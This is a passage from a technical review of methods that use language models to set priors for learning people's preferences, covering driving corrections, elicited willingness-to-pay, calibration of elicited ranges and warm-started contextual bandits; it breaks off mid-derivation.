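The learner starts from a bell curve centred on the current weight. The mask sets how narrow it is, through the precision Λ. When r is 1 the weight can move freely, and when r is 0 it is almost fixed. The proposed shift counts as a noisy measurement of the true shift, with a variance σ² that falls as the confidence rises. If δ is the change in the weight and ΔΦ is the change that the correction made to the feature, the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

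$$\delta\,\Delta\Phi - \frac{\Lambda}{2}\delta^2 - \frac{(\mu-\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The terms stand for the correction, the prior and the remark. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

The longer preprint, *QuickLAP* (2025), sets Λ close to 1 for a feature inside the mask and σ to roughly 1.2(1 − m)/m. Suppose the driver's correction alone would raise the weight on cone distance by 0.5, and GPT-4o proposes a shift of 2. At a confidence m of 0.9, the weight rises by 1.97, almost the whole proposal. At 0.5 it rises by 1.11, and at 0.3 by 0.67, not much more than from the correction alone.

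A wrong mask does less harm than a hypothesis with zero prior probability, because it stops the weight from updating for only one correction, and GPT-4o produces a new mask for the next remark. But if GPT-4o leaves out the same feature every time, the weight never moves from its initial value. The proposed shift also can't exceed five times the change in the feature, so if the driver mentions a puddle but the steering doesn't change the distance to it, the weight on puddles stays the same.

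### Results with simulated and real drivers

In the driving simulator, a program supplied four corrections per run, along with one of six remarks ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The error in the table is the squared difference between the learned and true weights, with both sets normalised so that only their relative sizes count.

| Scene | Steering only | Steering and mask | QuickLAP | Reduction against steering only |
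| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 70%. That figure matches the results in the two simple scenes but not in the two crowded ones, where a driver would most need the robot to distinguish between reasons.

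A version that used GPT-4o's proposed shift but left the steering out of the update did about as well as the full system, though GPT-4o's prompt still included the steering. The results were similar for a simulated robot arm, where errors were 0.043 for this version, 0.044 for the full system and 0.102 for physical corrections alone.

In a user study, fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and a microphone to teach the car a behaviour that the researchers had shown them. The error was 0.46 with both steering and speech, about a fifth lower than with steering only (0.58) or speech only (0.57). The reduction was statistically significant but much smaller than in the simple simulated scenes. Participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than the steering-only version (3.8 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale) and more collaborative, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.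 Because the researchers chose the behaviour, the study measures how well people can convey a given preference, not how well the system discovers their own.

### Were the confidence weights calibrated?

Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the proposed shift is right on average and that the confidence reflects GPT-4o's actual uncertainty, but nobody tested either assumption. They list calibration as an open problem and suggest deliberately changing the confidence values to see what happens.

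The confidences could be tested directly in the simulator, where the true weights are known. A confidence of 0.9 implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, so roughly two-thirds of the shifts proposed with that confidence should fall within 0.13 of the true shift. At a confidence of 0.5, the margin would be 1.2. GPT-4o would probably fail this test because of scale alone, since the prompt asks for shifts between 0 and 6, while the true weight on cone distance is 40 in three of the four scenes. The reported error ignores scale, so even a badly calibrated shift can produce a low error if the weights end up in the right proportions.

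The wording of the remark affected the average error, which was 0.28 after "Be careful" and 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone", compared with 0.51 for steering alone. The error may be larger after a vague remark because the shift is worse or because the confidence is lower, and we can't tell which from these averages. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Abi Nader and colleagues credit the confidence weights with preventing a wrong update, which is encouraging but only a single case.

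Even with calibrated confidence weights, the system would count part of the correction twice. GPT-4o's input already includes the effects of the steering when it proposes a shift, and the update then adds the steering again as if it were separate evidence. This pushes the estimate further in the direction of the steering than the evidence supports.

### When a feature is missing

Leaving a feature out of φ fixes its weight at zero, much as leaving a hypothesis off a list does. The learner also misreads the evidence, because it credits the missing feature's effect to whichever listed features tend to occur with it. In ordinary linear regression, the estimated weight of feature i settles at

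$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \gamma\, b_i$$

where γ is the weight of the missing feature and b_i is how much that feature rises with feature i when the other listed features stay the same. The logit model behaves similarly, though the formula is then only approximate.

OPEN prompts GPT-4 for topics only, so the list can't include an article's length. Suppose a reader wants a short article and has no interest in sport. If brevity has a weight of 2 in the reader's preferences, and sports reports score half a point higher on brevity than other articles, the learner will give sport a weight of about 1. The learner may then recommend a very long profile of a cyclist.

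The same prompt instructs GPT-4 to leave out features where the user's preference "would be obvious". This saves questions when GPT-4 is right, but a reader with an unusual taste then can't express it. OPEN can't detect the omission, because every answer is A or B, and one always looks somewhat more likely. GOOD has an "Unspecified" entry, so it may detect that nothing on its list fits.

Some of QuickLAP's participants ran into this problem when they told the car to move to the right lane, because its features measured how well it stayed centred in a lane but not which lane it was in. When this happens, QuickLAP relies more on the steering, which it can interpret only with the features it has. Mahmud and colleagues leave unknown concepts outside the scope of MAPLE, though they suggest having the language model propose new concepts.

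In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) let the list of features grow during the conversation. They object that OPEN's features are invented by a language model and may not predict real decisions. A language model can propose a feature at any point in GUIDE, but GUIDE accepts it only if it corresponds to measured properties of the options. The starting features and a population prior come from a survey of American investors.

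Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios, and measured how much of the initial regret each system removed per turn, up to the point where its regret was lowest. When GUIDE used only comparisons and its starting features, it removed 1.4% per turn for an investor who cared about sustainability and 3.4% for one who wanted geographic breadth. Allowing new features raised these rates to 24% and 28%. For a young investor seeking growth, whose wishes the starting features already covered fairly well, the rate rose only from 20% to 24%.

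The experiment also compared OPEN's invented features with a version of GUIDE that had neither new features nor survey-based priors. OPEN learned more slowly for the three conventional investors but faster for the other two (3.7% against 1.1%, and 6.9% against 3.8%). A language model's list may therefore be less precise than a designer's but cover more unusual wishes, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

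After one turn, the full GUIDE had an average regret of 0.28, against 0.68 for OPEN. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this partly to the population prior, but they also say GUIDE adds that prior only after at least two turns of looking for features. The early lead therefore more likely comes from the starting features, the new ones and the investor's opening message, which GUIDE can interpret and OPEN's learner can't. All five investors were language models whose hidden preferences were weighted sums of measured portfolio properties. GUIDE still couldn't model an investor's refusal to own tobacco shares if the data had no column for tobacco.

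## Numerical priors from stated trade-offs, and how well calibrated they are

The weight changes that GPT-4o proposed in QuickLAP were probably on the wrong scale. A language model is unlikely to guess the right scale, because weights in a choice model have no natural unit. An hour of someone's time is easier to price, and people write a lot about what their time is worth. In Agentic-Priors, Arcanjo and colleagues therefore have a language model estimate what a user would pay for each attribute of a choice, then convert those amounts into weights with a fixed formula.

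### From francs per hour to a weight

The main example is Swissmetro, a survey about a proposed underground maglev line in Switzerland. Travellers chose between this line, an ordinary train and, if they owned one, a car. The language model reads a short profile, for example of a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. It answers with three amounts in Swiss francs: how much she would pay to save an hour, how much more she would pay for the train than for Swissmetro if both took equally long, and how much more she would pay for the car than for Swissmetro under the same condition.

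Let V be the stated value of an hour. The weight on one minute of travel is then

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = -c\,\frac{V}{60}$$

where c is the utility of one franc, so the weight on cost is −c. Dividing by 60 converts francs per hour into francs per minute. The minus signs are there because people dislike both delay and expense.

The system then measures each attribute in standard deviations across all the options in the survey, so that minutes and francs become comparable. Arcanjo and colleagues fix the weight on cost at −1 on this new scale, which gives

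$$\theta_{\text{cost}} = -1, \qquad \theta_{\text{time}} = -\frac{V}{60}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{time}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

where s is an attribute's standard deviation. Suppose the language model states 30 francs an hour, and that travel times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes and costs one of 50 francs (these numbers are invented). Then θ_time is −0.5 × 60/50, or −0.6. Now take a train that is an hour slower than its rival and 20 francs cheaper. It loses 0.6 for time and gains 0.4 for cost, so its utility is 0.2 lower, and the logit model gives it a 45% chance. If the language model had stated 90 francs an hour, θ_time would be −1.8 and the chance 20%.

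These percentages assume known weights, but the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each weight. Averaging over the curves moves the predictions slightly towards even odds, to about 46% and 24%.

So the language model supplies only the ratios between the weights. The designers decide how much a franc matters and how wide the bell curves are. If they had fixed the weight on cost at −3, the same stated 30 francs an hour would give the slower train 35% instead of 45%. This choice seldom changes which option ranks first, so it has little effect on accuracy, but it can greatly change the log-loss.

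### Seven datasets

The other six datasets cover everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and in three Chinese cities, the choice between electric and petrol cars, six-packs of beer, and credit cards. The London data record real trips, while the rest come from surveys with hypothetical options. Fees and rates are disguised in the credit-card data, so for that dataset the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead of naming a price.

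From each dataset, Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people at random. They hid three of each person's choices, revealed the others one at a time, and scored how well each method predicted the hidden three. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, supplied the amounts, with one query per person. The researchers compared the result with four alternatives:

- The uninformed prior, with bell curves as wide as those of Agentic-Priors but centred on zero.
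- AutoElicit. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, have a language model play an expert and state a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in a regression. They repeat this with 100 rewordings of the prompt and mix the 100 bell curves into one prior. Arcanjo and colleagues had to write a new prompt for choice tasks, which AutoElicit was not built for.
- In-context prediction, in which the same language model sees the person's profile and past choices and directly states a probability for each option.
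- A population prior, fitted to the choices of everyone outside the test group.

At the cold start, the methods predicted these percentages of the hidden choices correctly:

| | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, no profile | Agentic-Priors, with profile | In-context | Population prior, with profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
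| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| US cars | 33.6 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Chinese cars | 36.3 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol | 48.5 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

With a profile, Agentic-Priors beats the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and the London trips, are partly due to a weak baseline, since the uninformed prior does worse than guessing on both. Compared with guessing, the gain is 28 points instead of 37 on Swissmetro, and 37 instead of 40 on the London trips. On electric cars, Agentic-Priors is only 3.5 points better than a coin toss.

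AutoElicit outperformed Agentic-Priors by 7 points on Swissmetro, even though Arcanjo and colleagues had used other Swissmetro travellers to choose the spread of their own prior. The difference was only just statistically significant, and not significant when AutoElicit also received the profiles. Agentic-Priors did better on the London trips, electric cars and beer datasets, and the results on the other three were inconclusive.

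The log-losses look quite different:

| | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, with profile | Population prior, with profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swissmetro | 1.092 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.725 |
| London trips | 1.405 | 1.583 | 1.128 | 0.625 |
| US cars | 1.101 | 1.220 | 0.989 | 0.789 |
| Chinese cars | 1.100 | 1.313 | 1.150 | 0.987 |
| Electric or petrol | 0.697 | 1.276 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
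| Beer | 1.098 | 1.314 | 1.048 | 0.932 |
| Credit cards | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.548 |

AutoElicit is worse than the uninformed prior on six of the seven datasets, including four where it picks the right option more often. Its prompts ask for weights without fixing a unit, which probably makes many of them far too large or too small. Agentic-Priors improves on the uninformed prior on every dataset except Chinese car buyers, but some of the improvements are tiny. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the options people chose rose from 49.8% to 50.2% for electric cars, and from 25% to 32% for the London trips.

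Stating amounts in money does not always prevent errors of scale. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated the test on three of the datasets with up to seven other open models. Most performed about as well as Qwen3-32B, but Gemma-3-12B produced implausibly large amounts. On Swissmetro it was only 5 points less accurate, but its log-loss was about 1.95, far worse than the uninformed prior's 1.09. Its successor, Gemma 4, did not have this problem.

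### How many surveyed people the prior is worth

The population prior did better than Agentic-Priors on all seven datasets, but it needs other people's choices, which a new product doesn't have. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to random surveys of 2 to 400 people to find how many people a survey needs before its prior does better than the language model's.

| | Survey size that matches the log-loss | Survey size that matches the accuracy |
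| --- | --- | --- |
| Swissmetro | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | under 6 |
| US cars | 7 | under 2 |
| Chinese cars | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

Measured by log-loss, the language model is worth about as much as survey data from 6 to 40 people. Each Swissmetro respondent answered nine questions, so ten respondents supply 90 choices. The language model is therefore very useful to an agent with no data, but it adds very little for a company that can run a pilot survey.

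The exchange rate also depends on how the population priors used for comparison are fitted. The prior for Chinese car buyers is worth six people, even though its log-loss is worse than the uninformed prior's, because population priors fitted to fewer than six people are badly overconfident. Fitting small surveys more cautiously would lower the rate.

A survey soon matches the language model because even a few respondents give a rough estimate of the average weights. When Arcanjo and colleagues combined the language model's centre with a spread estimated from a survey, the model's centre gave a better log-loss than the survey's own only for surveys of up to 15 people for beer and up to 10 for electric cars. With 25 or more people, the survey's centre was at least as good on every dataset.

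The user's own choices can make up for an uninformed prior even faster. On the London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior matched the accuracy of Agentic-Priors after a single observed choice. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors stayed 2 to 4 points more accurate to the end.

In-context prediction did not make good use of those choices. On four of the datasets it fell further behind as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. Capstick and colleagues found a possible reason. The weights implied by GPT-3.5's direct predictions were often close to zero, although the model gave informative weights when asked for them. Its updates agreed with Bayes' rule on one medical dataset but not on another.

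### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the person

Agentic-Priors gained an average of 19 points over the uninformed prior across the seven datasets with a profile of the user, and 16 points without one. So most of the benefit comes from what the language model has learned about people in general. Nearly everyone prefers a cheaper and faster trip, and text about travel gives some idea of how people weigh an hour against twenty francs.

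Profiles improved the prior by 15 points on the London trips, 8 on beer and 7 on Swissmetro, but made it 3 points worse on credit cards, a statistically significant loss. The population prior is a useful check because it can learn from real choices how much a profile matters. Profiles improved its accuracy by 7 or 8 points on the London trips and beer, but by less than 2 on every other dataset, so most of the profiles contained little information that helps predict choices.

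The content of the profiles probably explains the difference. The London profiles mention driving licences, household cars and free travel passes, and the beer profiles include how often someone buys beer and what they usually pay. These facts are close to records of past choices. The credit-card profiles contain only age, gender and income, which barely helped the population prior (74.5% against 74.1%). The language model still adjusted its answers to them and did worse as a result.

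For a tidying robot, this would mean that a language model can be quite useful in deciding what to do with crisp packets without knowing anything about the owner. Knowing that the owner is 67 and lives in Bern would help little in deciding what to do with the concert ticket.

### Stated ranges are too narrow

An agent also needs to know how far off the stated amounts might be. Arcanjo and colleagues first had the language model give a plausible range for each amount, and used its width as the prior's spread. They also tried querying the model eight times per person and using the variation among the answers. Both priors were far too narrow to learn from, so the researchers set every standard deviation to 1 themselves. The Swissmetro results show the problem:

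| Source of the spread | Accuracy, no choices | Log-loss, no choices | Accuracy, six choices | Log-loss, six choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated ranges | 66.5 | 0.883 | 70.1 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges × 4 | 65.7 | 0.908 | 72.9 | 0.703 |
| Stated ranges × 16 | 54.7 | 0.975 | 72.8 | 0.618 |
| Variation among eight answers | 70.1 | 0.821 | 72.1 | 0.765 |
| Fixed at 1 | 62.5 | 0.853 | 72.4 | 0.624 |

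The narrow priors do no harm before the traveller has made any choices. The logit model treats choices as somewhat random even when the weights are known exactly, which keeps its predictions from being too extreme. But the narrow priors limit how much the predictions improve once there are choices to learn from. Six choices reduce the log-loss by 0.23 with the fixed spread, but by only 0.04 with the stated ranges.

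The reason is visible in how a single choice changes the prior. Let x be the chosen option's attributes minus the rejected one's, μ the prior's centre and Σ its covariance matrix, which contains the spread of each weight and the correlations between them. After one choice between two options, the most probable weights θ satisfy

$$\theta - \mu = (1 - p)\,\Sigma\,x$$

where p is the probability that the updated weights give to the choice. If every weight has the same standard deviation σ and there are no correlations, Σx is just σ²x. Making σ 16 times smaller therefore makes the step about 256 times smaller. Suppose two options differ by one standard deviation in one attribute, and the user makes a choice that had a probability of 30%. With σ = 1, the weight moves by 0.57. With σ = 1/16, it moves by 0.003.

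Widening the ranges 16-fold made the prior learn as fast as the one with the fixed spread, but cold-start accuracy dropped to 54.7%. A single multiplier widens every range by the same factor, including any that were already wide enough, so the ranges were probably wrong relative to each other as well as too narrow overall.

Models are similarly overconfident outside travel choices. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for a best guess and a 95% interval for unknown quantities. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, report that the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time across those models. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have to be about 3 to 17 times as wide to contain it 95% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) used rough estimation problems with known answers,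 and found that the share of intervals containing the answer often levelled off well below the requested confidence level, even as that level rose.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) show in *OpenEstimate* that the error varies, which makes it harder to correct. They built 178 questions from public data on jobs, company finance and health. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. They combined such characteristics at random, so the answers were unlikely to appear in any training text. Six models stated a probability distribution for each answer.

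The best models were underconfident about jobs and overconfident about company finance, where 80% of the true values lay within three standard deviations of the stated mean, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. A model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on the health questions but not necessarily on the others. Changing the prompt, the temperature (which controls the randomness of the model's answers) or the format for stating the distribution made no meaningful difference.

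The priors in *OpenEstimate* were still useful. Their centres were about as accurate as estimates from five random samples of the data. When combined with five samples, o4-mini's prior gave a better estimate than an uninformed prior in about 70% of cases in every domain. With thirty samples, that share rose to 82% on company finance, but the advantage disappeared on health. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were about populations, not individual tastes, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well a newer model would guess what one traveller would pay.

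### Asking again

Averaging several answers to make up for the unreliability of one didn't help on Swissmetro. With the same fixed spread, averaging eight answers per person gave a slightly worse log-loss than using a single answer, both before any choices were observed and after each number of observed choices. The eight answers varied because the model samples its words at random, and their variation is weak evidence of how much travellers differ.

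Zou and Liu measured the problem on regression tasks such as predicting house prices, where the full data show roughly what the weights should have been. Their models were Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The errors in the stated weights had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between rewordings of the prompt and between the two companies' models on average. If K answers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them changes the error variance by a factor of

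$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

Averaging 20 answers would reduce the typical error by 78% if the errors were independent, but reduces it by about 2% when their correlation is 0.95. In practice, averages of up to 20 answers were no closer to the truth than single answers.

If a language model's answers to reworded prompts share an error, a method that treats them as independent evidence becomes more certain with each answer without reducing that error. AutoElicit avoids this false certainty by mixing the bell curves it gets from 100 rewordings, so the result reflects both their average width and the disagreement between them. But the 100 rewordings don't supply 100 independent opinions, and the width of each curve is still whatever the language model stated.

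Zou and Liu trace much of the shared error to the models' tendency to report how a feature relates to the outcome overall, when its weight should describe its effect with the other features held fixed. For example, bigger houses have more bedrooms and cost more, but an extra bedroom in a house of the same size may add little to the price. When they removed this component of the error from the California housing data, the correlations between different models' errors fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78.

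The same confusion could easily affect preferences. Someone may like Swissmetro only because it is fast, and a separate bonus for Swissmetro would then count its speed twice. Arcanjo and colleagues try to prevent this by stating in the prompt that time and cost are identical, but Zou and Liu found that better prompting did not fix the error in their own tasks.

### Wrong centre or wrong spread

A prior can fail because its centre is in the wrong place or because its spread is wrong, and predictions alone don't show which. Arcanjo and colleagues separated the two by swapping parts between their prior and a population prior fitted without profiles. The credit-card data give the clearest picture:

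| Centre | Spread | Accuracy, no choices | Accuracy, 11 choices | Log-loss, no choices | Log-loss, 11 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Fixed at 1 | 62.7 | 70.9 | 0.672 | 0.590 |
| Language model | Population | 63.7 | 77.5 | 0.669 | 0.523 |
| Population | Fixed at 1 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 0.562 | 0.547 |
| Population | Population | 74.1 | 77.9 | 0.549 | 0.483 |

Before any choices, the gap between the language model's prior and the population prior comes almost entirely from the centre. Giving the language model's prior the population's spread adds only 1 point, whereas giving it the population's centre adds almost 12. After eleven choices, the spread matters more. The language model's centre with the population's spread is then within half a point of the full population prior and ahead of the population's centre with the fixed spread.

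The population's spread helps because it shows which weights differ between people. Suppose someone picks a card that is better than its rival by one standard deviation in both annual fee and grace period. If both weights have the same spread, the update moves them by the same amount. If a survey shows a variance of 4 in sensitivity to fees and 0.25 in sensitivity to grace periods, the step (1 − p)Σx moves the fee weight 16 times as far as the grace-period weight, because the choice was probably about the fee.

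The centre also explains the cold-start gap in accuracy on the other datasets. Log-loss on Swissmetro is an exception, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. Replacing only the language model's centre improves the log-loss from 0.853 to 0.845, replacing only the spread worsens it to 0.898, and replacing both improves it to 0.753. So a good centre doesn't always produce good cold-start probabilities if the spread around it is wrong.

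The priors' centres seem to be wrong mostly in magnitude. Zou and Liu wrote three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, and described each situation to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without giving the formula. The model gave every relevant variable a weight with the right sign and every irrelevant variable a weight of exactly zero, but the magnitudes were off. In a choice model, the magnitudes determine whether someone is predicted to take a slow, cheap train or a fast, expensive one.

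Data can also set the prior's spread. When Zou and Liu estimated the spread from 20 examples, a badly wrong centre did about a quarter as much harm as it did with the language model's own spread. An agent at the cold start has no examples from its new user, so the spread has to come from someone else's data or a designer's guess.

### Which designer's prior lost

Agentic-Priors beat a zero-centred prior on all seven datasets, but that prior treats a traveller as equally likely to enjoy and to dislike paying more, which no transport planner believes. Capstick and colleagues used the same kind of baseline. Their most striking result came from predicting urinary infections in people with dementia from home sensor data. With a language-model prior, the predictions reached peak accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with zero-centred bell curves. The data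 were private, so the language model can't have memorised them, but the study didn't compare its prior with a clinician's.

The advantage is less certain against stronger baselines, even ones that are also centred on zero. Zou and Liu used the data to choose how tightly a prior should cluster the weights around zero, then compared the best such prior with a language model's on 18 public datasets selected by a fixed rule. With 20 training examples, the language model's prior was clearly better on six datasets, by 2% to 7%, and clearly worse on four, by 9% to 57%. The other eight were close. Two of the four datasets where it did worse were artificial and had misleading descriptions. Mixing the language model's prior with a vague one, weighted by how well each fitted the data, was much safer, with a regret of at most 7.5%.

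*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which statisticians use to get priors from human experts. The experts take a short course in probability, then work through a discussion with a facilitator. In one exercise, they distribute chips over a row of bins to match their beliefs. According to Capstick and colleagues, Selby's team found significant differences between such priors and those of four language models, though this doesn't show which were right. None of the seven choice datasets came with an expert's prior, so it is unknown whether a language model could do better than one.

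An expert might not even be needed, because Agentic-Priors' designers already supply knowledge that the uninformed prior lacks. They fix the weight on cost at −1, and their Swissmetro prompt states that time and cost reduce utility. A fairer baseline would therefore keep −1 for cost and set all the other weights to zero. In the example of the slower, cheaper train, this prior gives the train a 60% chance, and valuing time at the language model's 30 francs an hour lowers that to 45%. Without such a baseline, the 5 to 40 points can't be separated into what the language model knew about travellers and what its designers had already written down.

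## Recommenders that start from simulated preferences

Arcanjo and colleagues could ask a language model for prices because each weight in their models had a plain meaning, such as the value of an hour. A recommender's weights are often harder to interpret. They may link dozens of facts about a user to every feature of every product, and nobody could say what each weight should be. But a learning algorithm can fit them to thousands of choices that a language model makes in the role of a user, and the fitted weights then serve as the prior.

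### Learning from one choice at a time

Suppose a news site picks one article for each visitor. It finds out whether the visitor clicks on that article, but never whether they would have clicked on a different one. Researchers call this problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The articles are the arms, and the context is whatever information the site has about the visitor. If the site always shows the article with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps experimenting, it wastes visits on articles that are probably worse.

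Over T visitors, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t)\big)\right]$$

where a_t is the option that the agent showed to visitor t, a_t* is the best option for that visitor, and r_t is the reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called LinUCB. It describes each combination of visitor and option by a list of features x, and picks the option with the highest value of

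$$\hat\theta^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} x}, \qquad \hat\theta = A^{-1} b$$

The first term is the estimated reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which makes the agent try options it has little evidence about. After each choice, the algorithm adds xxᵀ to the matrix A and rx to the vector b, so A tracks how much evidence there is and b tracks the rewards. With a single feature of size 1, the bonus falls from α to about a tenth of α after 100 observations.

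Without earlier data, A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero. A warm start adds earlier observations, real or simulated, to both. In Bayesian terms, θ̂ is then the mean of a Gaussian prior and A is its precision, so every simulated choice added to A narrows the prior, whether or not the choice was realistic.

### Simulated users who choose between pairs

*Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) introduces "Contextual Bandits with LLM Initialization" (CBLI). The method draws made-up users at random, describes each one in words, and prompts a language model to adopt that persona and choose between two options. In the basic version, the model sees every pair in both orders, because its answer can depend on which option comes first. LinUCB, a contextual bandit algorithm, trains on the results. It then serves real users and uses their feedback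 to update the same matrix A and vector b that it learned from the simulated ones.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried having the model score each option from 0 to 100, but the average scores hardly differed between options. Comparisons worked better, and under certain assumptions they put the options in the right order. Suppose a user would respond to email i with probability p_i, an email that gets a response beats one that doesn't, and a coin toss settles ties. Then

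$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1 + p_i - p_j}{2}$$

Two emails with response rates of 6% and 2% give a win rate of 52%, but so do two with rates of 56% and 52%, which means the overall response rate can't be worked out from the win rate. A language model that picks the better email every time would also turn that 52% into 100%. This is a real risk, given how little the reasoned answers varied in Liu and colleagues' gambling study.

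Alamdari and colleagues tested CBLI on two problems. The first was choosing between four styles of fundraising email, such as formal or emotional. GPT-4o invented 1,000 donors, and its answers in their roles counted as the donors' true preferences. For the second, the researchers used a survey from July 2020 in which 1,970 Americans each made five choices between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in features like efficacy, side effects and country of origin. After 1,000 steps, the warm start had reduced regret by these percentages:

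| Model that simulated the users | Charity emails | Vaccine survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Small | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 20.3 |

The headline figures are 14% to 17% for the emails and 19% to 20% for the vaccines. No human took part in the email experiment, so its result measures how well three language models predict a fourth, GPT-4o. An agent pretrained on the same GPT-4o answers that it will later face gains 25.8%, and the other three models achieved between 55% and 66% of that gain.

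The vaccine result is much better evidence because real people made the choices, but it is less informative about exploration. With only two options, an agent that picks the wrong one also learns which one was right. With the features that Alamdari and colleagues define, swapping the two vaccines reverses the sign of x, so both get the same uncertainty bonus. The bonus therefore can't affect the agent's choice, and the experiment mostly tests how quickly LinUCB learns to predict survey answers.

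The simulated respondents had detailed profiles that included whether they thought vaccines were safe and whether they had ever had a flu jab. With GPT-3.5, the full profiles reduced regret by 19.2%, personal and demographic details alone by 15.3%, and health and vaccine details alone by 14.8%. The reduction from the full profiles fell to 14.9% after 2,000 steps and 8.1% after all 9,855. These percentages are shares of total regret, which keeps growing, so they can fall without the agent losing its early gains.

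### Adding errors to the simulated answers

CBLI helps only if the simulated users resemble the real ones. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how close the resemblance has to be. It used the vaccine survey and two others. In one, Americans chose which hypothetical immigrants to admit, and in the other they chose between holiday destinations. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 simulated the respondents.

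Before pretraining, the researchers corrupted a share of the simulated answers. In one version they replaced answers with random ones, and in the other they reversed them. With GPT-4o on the vaccine survey, reversing answers changed the reduction in regret as follows (negative numbers mean that the warm start did worse than an empty one):

| Answers reversed | 1,000 simulated answers | 3,000 | 10,000 |
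| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 60% | −4.8 | −10.9 | −21.5 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −19.5 | −32.4 |

The advantage remains when 30% of the simulated answers are reversed, mostly disappears at 40%, and becomes a disadvantage at 50%. The reversals come on top of the errors the language model already makes, so these rates do not measure how often it can be wrong about people. If its answers match people's 65% of the time (a hypothetical figure), reversing 30% of them lowers the match rate to 56%, reversing 40% lowers it to 53%, and reversing half lowers it to 50%. On those numbers, simulated answers that are only slightly better than chance would still help.

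The averages behave in a simple way. If y is the probability that a simulated user picks an option, reversing a share p of the answers changes it to

$$(1 - 2p)\,y + p$$

Differences between options are multiplied by 1 − 2p. When p is 30%, they shrink to 40% of their original size, but the better option still comes out ahead. At 50% they vanish, and above that the worse option looks better.

Simulated answers contain no information when half of them are reversed, yet they did more harm than an empty start. An empty start leaves the weights open, but ten thousand random answers fill A with evidence. The agent therefore begins very confident that the vaccines' features hardly matter, and real choices take a long time to change that. The overly narrow ranges in Agentic-Priors had the same fault, as their spread was worse than their centre.

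Bayley and colleagues found that replacing answers at random did much less harm than reversing them, and on the vaccine survey it never made the warm start consistently worse than an empty one. Much of the difference arises because a random choice between two options matches the original answer half the time, so even replacing every answer would reverse only half of them. Replacing 70%, the most they tried, reverses 35%, and the warm start still helps at that level, as the table shows.

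### The regret bound

Bayley and colleagues also derived a bound on regret in which the quality of the prior appears as a single number. Let θ* be the true weights, and let θ₀ and A₀ be the centre and precision that pretraining produces. The prior error is

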